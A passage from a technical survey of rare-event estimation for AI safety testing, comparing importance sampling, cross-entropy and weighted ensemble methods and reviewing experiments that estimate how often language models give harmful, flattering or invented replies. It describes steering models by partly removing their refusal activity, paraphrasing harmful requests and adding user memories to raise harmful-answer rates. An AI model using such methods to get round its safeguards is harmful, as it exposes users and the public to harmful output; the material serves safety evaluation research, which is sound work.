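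Adding components doesn't always help. In Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, the standard method is an improved version of cross-entropy that replaces the hard threshold with a gradual one. The tester has to choose the number of components. One of the test problems has three failure regions, and the third is easy to overlook because the system's behaviour changes abruptly near it. Each method ran 50 times with 1,000 draws per round. The reference probabilities came from 100 million plain Monte Carlo draws. At the rarest setting, the results were:

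| Method | Error of the average estimate | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 3 components | 24% | 7% |
| Standard, 6 components | 31% | 32% |
| Safe cross-entropy | 8% | 15% |

The published errors have no sign, but missing a failure region makes the estimate too low. By numerical integration, the most isolated of the three regions contributes about 23% of the failure probability at this setting. An error of 24% is therefore about what the standard method would give if it missed that region in nearly every run. Missing the same region repeatedly would also explain why the three-component runs agree so well with one another. A tester who averaged all 50 runs would report a standard error of about 1%.

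Unlike the standard method, the safe method of Gao and Karniadakis starts with 20 components and removes redundant ones as it runs. It also mixes in a heavy-tailed distribution, which produces extreme cases more often than a normal distribution would. All the draws come from this distribution at first, and its share then falls towards zero. In a second problem with four failure regions, the safe method's error never exceeded 2.5%. The standard method's error reached 58% with four components but stayed within 5% with two.

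The heavy-tailed distribution helps the method discover failure regions while it is learning. Unlike a defensive component, it has almost disappeared by the last round, which produces the final estimate, so the final sample has no protection if the learning phase misses a region. The 8% error at the rarest setting suggests that some runs still missed a region, or that the final proposal covered the third region poorly.

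In both studies, the score rose as a case approached failure. For class B it may not rise, because almost identical conversations can lead to either a harmless answer about back pain or a dangerous one.

### Proposals that return zero

Lorek and colleagues studied a different way a learned proposal can go wrong. Rare failures cluster tightly, so a normal distribution fitted to them is narrow. For estimating the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 4, the cross-entropy fit has a variance of 0.047. The importance weights have finite variance only if the proposal's variance is at least 0.5, so a proposal that fits the typical failures almost perfectly can be unusable for estimating their probability.

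Their method first looks for the failure region and then refines the proposal. It uses the limit on width described in the previous section to prevent such narrow fits. They tested versions with and without this limit on seven problems with failure probabilities between about 5 in a million and 4 in 1,000. They ran each version 20 times on each problem, with 100,000 draws per run. The first stage returned zero or an undefined number in 99 of the 140 runs without the limit and in none of the runs with it.

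An estimate of exactly zero is less dangerous than one that is half the true value, because the tester can see that the proposal found no failures. The count of failed runs also leaves out partial misses, since a run that finds only one of two regions would count as a success. The accuracy figures are more informative. On a problem with two failure regions, estimates from refined proposals with the limit differed from the reference value by less than 1% on average, so the proposals can't have missed an important region. But Lorek and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss regions in other problems. They also tried searching for regions by climbing towards failure from many random starting points, and found that this can systematically miss some of them.

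On the same problem with two regions, they compared their method with a defensive mixture that took 10% of its draws from deployment:

| Proposal | Estimate (per million) | Variance reduction compared with plain Monte Carlo | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive mixture, α = 0.1 | 4.77 | 1,730 times | 7.5% |
| Width limit only | 4.80 | 29,500 times | 1.8% |
| Full method with final refinement | 4.79 | 777,000 times | 0.4% |

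The defensive mixture looks much worse, but the deployment draws can't account for most of the difference. The bound in the previous section implies that adding 10% of such draws to a proposal with a spread of 1.8% would raise the spread to about 2% at most. The learned part of the defensive proposal must therefore have been worse too. Lorek and colleagues used the mixture throughout the learning phase, which changes what the method learns. A tester can avoid this by training the proposal first and adding the deployment draws afterwards.

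The comparison also says little about missed regions, since all three proposals reached both.

### Counting unexplored cases as failures

Every method so far counts a region with no draws as contributing nothing to the failure rate. Arief and colleagues propose Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE), which instead counts a case as a possible failure unless earlier tests show that it must be safe. It then estimates the total probability of all possible failures, which is an upper bound on the failure rate.

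To conclude that untested cases are safe, the method relies on an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity. If an input fails, any input that is at least as extreme in every coordinate must also fail. It follows that if an input is safe, every milder input is safe too. With two inputs, one safe test at (3, 2) shows that the whole rectangle between (0, 0) and (3, 2) is safe. The method has five steps:

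1. Draw inputs with any rare-event method, run the system on each, and label them as safe or failing.
2. Form the rectangle for every safe input. Together, the rectangles make up the region that the tests have shown to be safe.
3. Train a neural network to separate safe inputs from failing ones, then make it stricter until everything it calls safe lies inside that region. The remaining inputs are the possible failures, and they include all the real ones.
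4. Find all the dominating points of the possible failures with an optimiser, which can search the network exactly because its boundary consists of flat pieces.
5. Draw from a mixture centred on those points and estimate the probability of a possible failure.

The tester could skip the network and use the rectangles directly, but their jagged outline creates many unnecessary dominating points. In the two-dimensional problem, the rectangles gave 64 dominating points and the network gave two. The network affects how tight the bound is, but the guarantee that the bound isn't too low comes from monotonicity.

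In that problem, Deep-PrAE learned from the draws of the same single-distribution cross-entropy run whose estimate was 50% too low, yet its bounds always contained the true value. The draws hadn't shown the neglected region to be safe, so the method counted it as a possible failure. But its bounds can be loose. For a ten-step random walk, the upper bounds were up to 2.5 times the true probability.

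The main application is a driving test in which an automated car follows a human-driven car for 60 seconds. The human driver's throttle changes randomly every four seconds, which gives 15 normally distributed inputs, and the test fails if the cars collide. With 10,000 draws, plain Monte Carlo recorded no collisions at any setting. A single-distribution cross-entropy run and adaptive multilevel splitting, which approaches failure through a series of intermediate levels, both gave stable estimates. Two more flexible methods gave higher estimates, so Arief and colleagues concluded that the stable ones were too low. They report that Deep-PrAE could check whether the collision rate is below 1 in 100 million with about 1,000 simulation runs in 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain Monte Carlo.

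The driving test provides weaker evidence than the artificial problems because its true collision rate is unknown. Monotonicity is also uncertain. Arief and colleagues checked it by plotting two inputs at a time for the first five of the 15 inputs, and they later describe the test only as close to monotone. Monotonicity could fail if, for instance, harder braking by the lead car early on slowed the automated car enough to prevent a later collision.

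### Whether conversations could be monotone

To use Deep-PrAE on a chatbot, a tester would have to describe each conversation by a list of numbers such that raising any of them never turns a failure into a safe reply. Some features of class B might meet this requirement. For example, the assistant is probably more likely to overlook the warfarin when more messages separate its mention from the question about back pain. Other features make a failure less likely. If the user says in June that she is worried about bleeding, the conversation becomes more openly medical and the assistant more careful. A feature such as "amount of medical content" could therefore make a failure more likely at first and less likely later.

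Even a good list of features leaves out most of the text. Two conversations with the same feature values can lead to different replies, and so can the same conversation sampled twice. One safe reply therefore shows very little about milder conversations. The tester could count a context as failing if its failure probability is above some limit, but would have to sample many replies to each context to classify it.

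The tester can at least try to disprove the monotonicity assumption by looking for a pair of conversations in which the milder one fails and the more extreme one is safe. One such pair refutes it for that list of features. Finding none in a few thousand tests doesn't prove the assumption, particularly if the tests contain no class B failures.

Having many features is also a problem. With 15 independent features, a single safe test would have to be in the top 1 in 15,000 for every feature at once to show that all but 1 in 1,000 conversations are safe. Many safe tests together can cover more than one test can, but each must still be extreme on several features. With hundreds of features, the region shown to be safe would be tiny and the upper bound close to 100%.

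Arief and colleagues suggest that one could train a model to map a system's inputs to new coordinates in which failures are monotone. For conversations, the model would have to learn the mapping from known failures, and it might well be wrong for unknown ones. Until someone demonstrates such a mapping, Deep-PrAE can't provide a valid upper limit on a chatbot's failure probability.

A tester could still use the learned region to decide where to sample, then run the chatbot itself to identify the failures. Arief and colleagues tried this variant on the two-dimensional problem and got accurate estimates, although the variant has no guarantee.

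### Diverse proposals with the same blind spot

A tester who combines many different proposals can still miss a kind of failure if the proposals share a flaw. If each of five proposals has a 50% chance of missing some kind of failure, and the misses are independent, the probability that all five miss it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But if in 30% of cases they all miss it because of something they have in common, such as a list of risky topics, that probability is at least 30%, and adding more proposals with the same list can't reduce it below 30%.

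Different proposals for testing a chatbot can miss the same failures. A tester might use one proposal that selects conversations with a safety classifier, one built from past failures, and one that tilts replies to openly risky questions. All three favour class A. If each gives class B a probability of 1 in 10 million, their mixture does too, so it misses class B as often as any one of them. Used separately, the three proposals would also give the same estimate, about 8 in 100,000, and the tester could easily mistake this agreement for evidence that the estimate is correct.

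Some simulations show such agreement. In the two-dimensional problem of Arief and colleagues, adaptive multilevel splitting was 30% to 40% too low and single-distribution cross-entropy was 50% too low, although the two methods work on different principles. In the three-region problem of Gao and Karniadakis, doubling the number of components didn't help the standard method find the third region, because the components were all fitted to the same draws.

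The consequences depend on what the proposals share. If they share a list of risky topics or a collection of past failures, they all undersample class B, but draws from deployment will eventually include it. If they share a judge that accepts ibuprofen recommendations, class B counts as safe wherever the draws come from, so the tester has to change the judge; adding a proposal or increasing the share of deployment draws can't correct the error.

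Comparing the proposals reveals a missed failure region only if at least one of them covers it. The earlier check with known failures also works here. In the two-proposal example at the start of this section, the class B failures from proposal 2 have an enormous weight under proposal 1 alone, which shows that proposal 1 misses them. The tester can also leave out one proposal's draws and recompute the estimate, with weights based on the mixture of the others. Leaving out proposal 2 lowers the estimate from 20 to 8 in 100,000. A drop this large is a reason to look for more kinds of failure, since the last proposal added was still finding new ones. If the estimate doesn't change, either the proposals already cover all the important failures or they all miss the same ones.

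A proposal is more likely to have different blind spots from the others if it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of which inputs are dangerous. A tester could sort the deployment log into 100 groups by length, subject and the time between messages, then draw equally from each group. Suppose one group, making up 0.2% of deployment, contains the long histories that end with a health question and includes all the class B failures. Drawing equally raises this group's share to 1%, so 10,000 draws contain about six class B failures instead of 1.2. The chance of missing class B entirely falls from 30% with plain Monte Carlo to about 0.25%. This gain depends on class B belonging to a small group. If class B were spread across a group that makes up 30% of deployment, the same proposal would produce it 30 times less often than plain Monte Carlo, so the mixture should still include the deployment distribution.

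## Experiments on language models with a reference probability

In simulations, researchers can calculate the true failure probability or estimate it from millions of quick draws. Nobody can add up the probabilities of all the harmful replies that a language model might write, and every draw means running the model. Researchers therefore compare importance sampling estimates with a reference probability, which they usually get by brute force, drawing thousands of replies from the original model and counting the failures. Almost all of these experiments fix the prompt and tilt only the reply. In these experiments, importance sampling needs much less computation when the proposal suits the failure, and one experiment measures what happens when it doesn't.

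### What a brute-force reference can reveal

A count of failures has sampling error, which limits the mistakes it can reveal. If 10 out of 10,000 plain draws are failures, the reference is 1 in 1,000, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. A proposal that missed half of the failures would give an estimate of 0.5 in 1,000, which is just inside that interval. With 100 failures, the interval extends about 20% on either side of the reference, so the same mistake would put the estimate well outside it. With a single failure, the top of the interval is more than 200 times the bottom, so almost any estimate is consistent with the reference.

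Comparing estimates with reference probabilities across many prompts helps detect underestimation, even if no single comparison is conclusive. A proposal that always misses half of the failures will give estimates that are too low for most prompts.

### Steered replies to 313 harmful queries

Angell and colleagues tested five open models on 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful queries, without jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to find the internal activity associated with refusing, then steered the model by partly removing that activity. They searched on 10% of the queries to set the strength of the steering and the mixing and switching described earlier, and used the resulting proposal for all queries. For each query, they drew 1,000 replies from the proposal and 10,000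 from the original model.

Most of the estimates were close to the reference, and Angell and colleagues reported a 10- to 20-fold saving. In a second experiment, they estimated how often two models flatter the user or invent facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain Monte Carlo at every sample size. Its advantage was largest for flattery, the rarer trait.

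These comparisons could have revealed a missed region. If the steered models had rarely produced a kind of reply that made up most of the harm, many estimates would have been well below their references. That didn't happen for the more common failures, where the references are reliable. However, the proposals suited these failures unusually well, because the steering was designed to produce every failure tested. The judge scores how much a reply helps with a harmful request, and removing the tendency to refuse produces replies that help. For flattery and invented facts, the researchers built the steering from examples of those traits.

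The comparison also leaves out every query with a reference probability of zero. The table shows how many queries this affects, assuming the references come from the same 10,000 draws that Angell and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper.

| Model | Queries with a harmful reply when the model always picks its likeliest token | Queries with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 draws | Queries left out |
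|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 36% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 73% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 82% |

The safest models therefore had the fewest test queries, about 85 for Phi-4 and 56 for Olmo. Leaving out queries with a reference probability of zero can't hide an underestimate, because no estimate can be below zero. It could hide overestimates, such as an estimate of 1 in 100 for a query that produced no harmful replies in 10,000 draws.

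The exclusion also makes accurate estimates look too low. Suppose that a query's true harm probability is 3 in 100,000. The query enters the comparison only if its 10,000 draws contain a harmful reply, which has a 26% chance of happening. Its reference is then at least 10 in 100,000, so a correct estimate looks less than a third as large as it should be. Points below the line are therefore weak evidence of a missed region when the query rarely produces harmful replies.

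Angell and colleagues also raised every estimate below 1 in a million to that value, which lets them show zeros on a logarithmic scale. An estimate of zero then counts as an error of two orders of magnitude when the reference is 1 in 10,000. This choice affects the measured advantage over plain Monte Carlo, because at that harm probability about 90% of plain Monte Carlo runs with 1,000 draws contain no failure and so give an estimate of zero. With a floor of 1 in 100,000, the error for each of these runs would have been one order of magnitude.

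Some of the estimates are too small to check by brute force. For one query to Phi-4, the estimated harm probability is 5 in a trillion. The model may be that safe on this wording, or the steered model may produce only an unusual kind of harmful reply and miss a more common one. Ten thousand draws from the unsteered model can't distinguish these cases if the harm probability is well below 1 in 10,000 in both.

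Angell and colleagues also tried to predict the worst query that a model will meet after release. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 1 in 1,000 test queries exceeds τ, a thousand new queries have a 63% chance of including at least one such query. In the experiment, 7,725 rewordings of the benchmark's queries were randomly divided into 30% for testing and 70% for the "deployment" to be predicted, and the predictions were accurate. This experiment could not reveal a missed region, because the random division puts rewordings of the same requests in both sets, and the harm probabilities in both sets are importance sampling estimates. A kind of reply that the steered model misses would therefore be missing from both the prediction and the result.

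### References for events as rare as one in a billion

Yang and colleagues chose simpler events to obtain much better reference probabilities. In most of their 319 events, a particular token appears somewhere in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. The models were GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. For each event, they trained a modified copy of the model to produce the token more often and used it as the proposal.

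For an event with a probability of 1 in a billion, a brute-force reference with a 10% standard error would take about 100 billion draws. Yang and colleagues avoid this by using the model's own probabilities. They draw ordinary texts from the original model and, at each position, read off the probability that the target token v comes next:

reference = average over texts of Σ p(v | text so far)

The sum runs over all positions up to the first appearance of v. Each term is the chance that v appears there for the first time, so the average over texts equals the probability that v appears at all. Every text contributes to the estimate, even though v almost never occurs, and the same texts provide reference probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. For the rarest events, the estimated standard error was about 1% of the reference.

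The error measure is the 95th percentile, over repeated estimates, of the number of powers of ten between the estimate and the reference. For GPT-2 Small, the next table gives the number of draws needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference. The last column also accounts for training the proposal.

| Event | Probability | Draws from the trained proposal | Plain draws | Saving in draws | Saving in computation |
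|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token within 50 tokens (average of ten events) | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 1,103 | 92 million | 84,000 times | 949 times |
| "the", "was", "connect" in this order | 1.25 in a million | 1,152 | 2.4 million | 2,090 times | 35 times |
| "the", "was", "connect" in any order | 3.7 in a million | 4,096 | 805,000 | 196 times | 11 times |
| "the", "was", "and" in this order | 2.6 in 1,000 | 96 | 1,156 | 12 times | 0.017 times |

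The reduction in draws grows as the event becomes rarer, which helps explain why it is so much larger than the 10- to 20-fold reduction that Angell and colleagues report. For the common event in the last row, importance sampling needs about 60 times as many draws as plain Monte Carlo, because training a proposal for a single token takes 38,400 draws. The other events also need a training run before the first estimate.

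The two "connect" rows suggest that failures that can happen in several ways are harder to estimate. Three words can appear in six orders, and the proposal has to cover all of them. Although the any-order event is three times as likely as the ordered one, estimating it takes more than three times as many draws from the proposal.

Yang and colleagues also observed underestimation directly. When they made the penalty for departing from the original model too weak, the proposal concentrated on a few ways of producing the event and the estimates became far too low. Some versions of the cross-entropy method, which refits the proposal to its own best draws, either failed to make the event common enough or narrowed to a small subset of the ways of producing it. On texts of 50 tokens, the cross-entropy baselines in the main comparison were not measurably more efficient than plain Monte Carlo.

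The published error measure is too coarse to show moderate missed regions, although references this precise should make them easy to see. An estimate that always missed 60% of the failures, like the typical estimate in the running example, would have an error of only 0.4 powers of ten. That meets the factor-of-ten criterion and even the strictest threshold in the averaged results, 0.5 (a factor of about three). With 128 draws per estimate, the average error for the rarest events was 1.17 powers of ten, a factor of 15. These results are good evidence that the trained proposals find the right order of magnitude, but not that they cover all the important routes.

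The references could also miss the same texts as the proposals. Some tokens are word fragments that almost always follow one particular beginning. Suppose such a token has a probability of 1 in a billion, and half of this comes from texts containing a rare name that appears once in 2 billion texts. Unless the reference uses billions of texts, the name will probably not occur in any of them, and the reference's estimated standard error will still be small. If the proposal doesn't make the name more common, the estimate and the reference will agree at half the true value.

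The search signal was also nearly ideal. For single tokens, training raises the probability of the target token at every position, so it favours every route to the event. The experiment with alternatives to "connect", described earlier, is the only one in which Yang and colleagues deliberately used a signal that missed some routes, and its estimates got worse.

### Sampling from the original model without wasting draws

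It is also possible to concentrate on likely failures without any tilted model. In physics, researchers have used weighted ensemble sampling since 1996 to simulate rare events such as two proteins binding to each other. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply it to text. All the words come from the original model, but the method stops at intervals to decide which half-written replies deserve more continuations:

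1. Start N replies to the same prompt, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the original model extend every reply by a few tokens.
3. Sort the partial replies into bins, so that those in the same bin seem about equally likely to end in failure.
4. Give each occupied bin about the same number of replies, by copying some at random and dropping others. Divide the bin's total weight equally among its new members.
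5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the replies are complete, then add up the weights of the failures.

Suppose 1,000 replies are being generated and 20 of them have taken a hostile tone. Weighted ensemble sampling replaces these 20 with 500 copies, which share a total weight of 0.02, and keeps 500 ordinary replies with a total weight of 0.98. If a tenth of the hostile replies end in failure, plain Monte Carlo would produce about 2 failures in 1,000 replies. Weighted ensemble sampling produces about 50, each with a weight of 0.00004, so the estimate is still 0.002. The 50 failures carry less information than 50 independent ones because they were copied from only 20 partial replies.

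The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins because copying and dropping leave each bin's total weight unchanged and every copy continues with the original model's probabilities. Equal sharing also limits the weights. With M bins, each bin has about N/M replies and a total weight of at most 1, so no reply can weigh more than M/N. That is M times the weight of a plain draw, the same limit as for a defensive mixture with α = 1/M.

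The method can still miss failures. If one of ten bins contains ordinary-looking replies and holds 95% of the weight, it gets only a tenth of the sampled replies. A dangerous reply that looks ordinary until its last sentence is then 9.5 times less likely to appear than in a plain sample of the same size. Liu and colleagues prove that extra bins can increase the variance when they don't separate dangerous replies from harmless ones. Splitting a bin into parts of 90% and 10% that are equally dangerous increases its contribution to the variance by 64%.

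They first group the replies by the model's internal activity, because a judge can't tell much from the first few words. Later they group them by the judge's score. They tested the method on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, with a classifier that scores how toxic each story is. They compared it with two tilted methods. One was the steering method of Angell and colleagues, run from its published code. The other was twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which learns to predict from a partial text whether it will end in failure and uses the prediction to guide the writing.

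For a story that begins with a girl finding an old cabinet, the reference was 1.24 in 100,000. Each method had 14,336 draws per run, including the draws for training:

| Method | Average estimate (in 100,000) | Spread between runs (in 100,000) | Runs with an estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% |
| Steering | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, bins from the judge's score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% |
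| Weighted ensemble, bins from internal activity, then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, random bins | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% |

Liu and colleagues rank the methods by how close their averages are to the reference rate, but that rate is too imprecise to support the ranking. It is based on only 13 toxic stories in 1,048,576 plain draws, which gives 1.24 in 100,000 with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 2.1. Every average except the one for random bins lies within that interval.

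The spread between runs is more informative. Plain Monte Carlo with 14,336 draws would have a spread of about 2.9 in 100,000. The best weighted ensemble version in the table is therefore about twice as efficient, but its spread is still larger than the probability it estimates, so a single run could easily be far too low. Both tilted methods are less efficient than plain Monte Carlo once their training draws are counted. The number of runs is unclear. The paper gives it as 40, but the 2.9% rate of zero estimates fits one run in 34, while one in 40 would be 2.5%.

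### Widening the definition of failure after sampling

The experiment that comes closest to testing a missed region used the same story model with a different opening, about a rhinoceros in a forest. Liu and colleagues built each proposal to find stories with a toxicity score of at least 5. They then lowered the threshold in steps and re-estimated the failure rate from the same samples. A developer might similarly reuse saved replies after updating a safety policy, because new ones are expensive to generate.

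| A story counts as a failure from a score of | Reference (in 100,000) | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Steering | Weighted ensemble (three versions using internal activity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (original definition) | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 3.8 to 4.3 |
| 4.5 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 6.4 to 6.8 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 11.9 to 12.4 |
| 3 | 28.9 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 28.5 to 29.5 |

Under the original definition, both tilted methods gave estimates within 8% of the reference. At the lowest threshold, twisted sequential Monte Carlo underestimated the reference by 61% and steering by 58%. Three weighted ensemble versions stayed within about 2%, and a fourth, which used only the judge's score, overestimated it by 14%.

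Imprecision in the reference can't explain these shortfalls, because the plain sample contains about 303 failures at the lowest threshold, which gives a standard error of 6%. About 85% of those failures have scores between 3 and 5, which the proposals were not designed to produce. A proposal that missed all of this 85% would have left the estimate at about 4.4 in 100,000. The estimates rose by roughly 7 in 100,000 but should have risen by 24.5, so the samples captured a little under a third of the added failures.

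A theorem in the same paper describes how bad this can get. Let ρ be the share of the widened failure probability that is new, and η the probability that the old proposal gives to the new failures. The variance of the reused estimate, divided by the square of the true probability, is at least

(1/n) × (ρ²/η − 1)

In the running example, a tester might have defined failure as class A and added class B later. Then ρ is 0.6, η is 1 in 10 million and n is 10,000. The bound gives a standard error of at least 19 times the failure rate, which matches the earlier calculation.

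The theorem also implies that improving a proposal for one definition of failure makes it less suitable for reuse with another. The ideal proposal for the original definition produces only failures under that definition, so η is zero and reweighting cannot recover failures that count only under the new definition. Weighted ensemble samples don't have this problem because only the bins depend on the definition of failure, and the estimate is unbiased for any bins.

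This experiment is unusual because the missed region was known in advance and the reference was good enough to measure it. The conditions also favoured weighted ensemble sampling, because a story that scores 4 is likely to resemble one that scores 5, so bins designed for the old failures also helped to find the new ones. Class B failures don't resemble class A failures in this way. The figures come from a single story opening and a very small model, so the size of the shortfall may not carry over to chatbots.

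A tester who widens the definition of failure can use any outputs in the old sample that newly count as failures as known failures in the earlier check. If there are none, the estimate stays the same, but that is no reason to trust it.

### A zero estimate on a real safety benchmark

Liu and colleagues also tested larger models on StrongREJECT queries. For Llama-3.1-8B, the table shows average estimates over five runs, with references from 10,000 plain draws:

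| Type of request | Reference | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Steering | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.18% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 0.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0 | 0.57% | 0.31% |

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo found no failures for the illegal goods request, but the reference estimate is 0.25% (25 failures in 10,000 draws), so the true rate is clearly above zero.

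The budget explains much of this. Each run had 1,024 draws, and the two tilted methods used 768 of them for training, which left only 256 for the estimate. The training appears to have failed. For the disinformation request, 1.56% of the replies from twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 2.34% of those from steering were failures, compared with 2.59% for the original model. A proposal that produces failures less often than the original model has no advantage. Angell and colleagues used 1,000 draws per query for the estimate alone and tuned one proposal for the whole benchmark, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well steering works under the conditions they designed it for.

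Failures at these rates are common enough for plain Monte Carlo to estimate. With 1,024 plain draws per run, the average of five runs would typically be off by about 9% for disinformation, 7% for harassment and 28% for illegal goods. The weighted ensemble averages were off by 14%, 16% and 26%, so weighted ensemble had no clear advantage over plain Monte Carlo in this test. Liu and colleagues compare it only with the two tilted methods.

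Here the usual diagnostics gave some warning, since the effective sample size among failing replies was between 0 and 6 for every method in the table, clearly too low for a precise estimate. But a tester who allowed for this imprecision could still have been misled. For harassment, twisted sequential Monte Carlo had an effective sample size of 2.2, which suggests a standard error of about two thirds of the estimate, or 0.5 percentage points. The reference is about six such standard errors above the estimate. For the illegal goods request, steering found about one failure per run. A tester could tell from its effective sample size of 1 that the estimate was unreliable, but not that it was more than twice the reference.

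### Tilted inputs and other recent methods

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025), from the Alignment Research Center, is the main experiment with tilted inputs. It studies how often random inputs produce a particular token. One of its proposal distributions favours inputs that give the target token a high score and explores them through small random changes. Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, which doesn't require finding any input that produces the token. This test could reveal a missed region because the reference probabilities come from random inputs of every kind. Yang and colleagues object that these reference probabilities are based on few hits and therefore vary a lot.

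Researchers published several related methods in 2026. Cao and colleagues made Wu and Hilton's input search more efficient. Parulekar and Liu work on a similar problem, but their method moves through the model's internal activity in stages, each closer to producing the target token. This activity may not correspond to any text a user could type, so the results also depend on how well the method keeps to realistic activity. Four of the researchers behind the weighted ensemble paper had already combined twisted sequential Monte Carlo with a series of intermediate levels.

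Dorman and colleagues tilt replies to several degrees and combine the samples, much as multiple importance sampling does. They explore replies by repeatedly changing part of a text and keeping or rejecting the change. Their experiments measured the readability of children's stories and used plain Monte Carlo as the reference, so the rarest results remain unchecked. Yang and colleagues therefore tested the method on their token events, with 38% more computation than they gave their own method. It was accurate for moderately rare events but recorded no hits for events with a probability below about 1 in 100,000. Yang and colleagues attribute the missing hits to the small changes, which make it hard to reach very different kinds of text.

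These experiments either fix the prompt or draw artificial inputs from a distribution with a known formula. None of them reweights whole conversation histories, and Angell and colleagues only outline an extension to several turns. The accuracy results therefore apply to the reply part of the importance weight, p(x|c)/q(x|c). The class B failures of the running example depend mainly on the context part, p(c)/q(c), which none of these experiments tests in a comparable way.

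Such a test looks feasible for a developer with a large log. At the class B rate of 12 in 100,000, a plain sample as large as OpenAI's 1.3 million conversations would contain about 156 failures, which would give a reference estimate with a standard error of 8%. The developer could then draw 10,000 histories from the same log with a risk-tilted proposal and compare the two estimates. An estimate that missed class B would be 60% too low, an error much larger than the reference's standard error.

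## Observations of failures in contexts that testers did not sample

The comparison proposed at the end of the previous section would show how many of a chatbot's real failures a risk-tilted proposal misses. Until a developer publishes one, the evidence is indirect. Researchers have measured how much a model's safety changes with the wording of a request, the user's stored memories and the length of the conversation, and OpenAI has described failures that its own tests missed. This work shows which contexts a proposal can easily leave out, but none of it reweights contexts to match deployment, so it can't give the share of failures in a missed region.

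### The same request in other words

Angell and colleagues asked xAI's Grok-3 to paraphrase 309 of the StrongREJECT queries in 25 ways each. They didn't ask for jailbreaks, and most of the paraphrases are about as openly harmful as the originals. They then estimated the harm probability of each wording by importance sampling. The table shows the results for two queries.

| Request | Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 paraphrases |
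|---|---|---|---|
| How to make someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5 in a trillion | 1.5 in 1,000 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 in 10 million | 1.4 in 1,000 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |
| How to spread xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 in 10 million | 19% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 in 10 million | 28% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 2 in 10,000 | 45% |

The last column overstates the effect of a typical paraphrase, because it shows the highest of 25 estimates. But the increases are not just noise. For each of 100 queries, Angell and colleagues drew 100 plain replies to the original wording and 100 to the worst paraphrase. The share of queries with at least one harmful reply rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, from 11% to 61% for Llama and from 17% to 64% for Qwen.

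The most extreme ratio, 300 million for Phi-4 on the first request, is much less certain, because brute force can't confirm an estimate of 5 in a trillion. Finding no failures in 10,000 plain replies to the original wording would establish only a fivefold difference. The evidence for the xenophobia request is more convincing, because the same result there would confirm a difference of at least 600 times. Some paraphrases also soften the request. One query is about how to beat up a neighbour without getting caught, and its paraphrase is about how to "physically confront" him and avoid detection, so a model might reasonably treat them differently.

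A tester who writes one wording per request can badly underestimate the failure rate for that request, even with a perfect estimate for that wording. Suppose users phrase the xenophobia request in 26 equally common ways (the original and the 25 paraphrases), and Phi-4 gives harmful replies almost only to the worst one. The true rate for this request is then 19%/26, or about 1 in 140, but a tester who uses only the original wording reports about 1 in a million. Picking ten of the 26 wordings at random would give the tester a 38% chance of including the worst one.

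However, all these wordings are still openly harmful, so a classifier that recognises risky topics would probably flag most of them. A tester who draws flagged conversations from a log would therefore see the wordings that real users choose. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on a short list of handwritten prompts, but it provides little evidence about class B.

### Harmful requests after harmless histories

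A user's history can make an assistant less safe even if nothing in it looks dangerous. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, gave five models the same harmful queries with and without memories of the user. The memories came from simulated conversations about hobbies, work and daily routines, and each of five memory systems retrieved three memories per query. In one example, memories of hiking led the assistant to treat a malicious request as a question about campfires.

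The table gives the share of queries that received a harmful answer, averaged over eight types of harm and, for the assistants with memory, ten simulated users.

| Model | Without memory | With memory (range over five systems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

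The relative increases range from 16% to 244%. A tester who left out the memories could therefore report less than a third of the true rate for DeepSeek. The rates come from benchmark queries, so they don't show how often real users with such histories make harmful requests.

Guo and colleagues also added conversations on a single theme, such as money trouble, illness or loneliness, to the histories. In a test with GPT-4o, harmful answers became more common mainly when the theme matched the query. A tester who pairs queries with random histories can therefore undersample the pairs most likely to produce a failure. Suppose 2% of users have a history of money trouble but send half of all harmful financial requests. With random pairing, these requests would be matched with a history of money trouble 25 times less often than in deployment.

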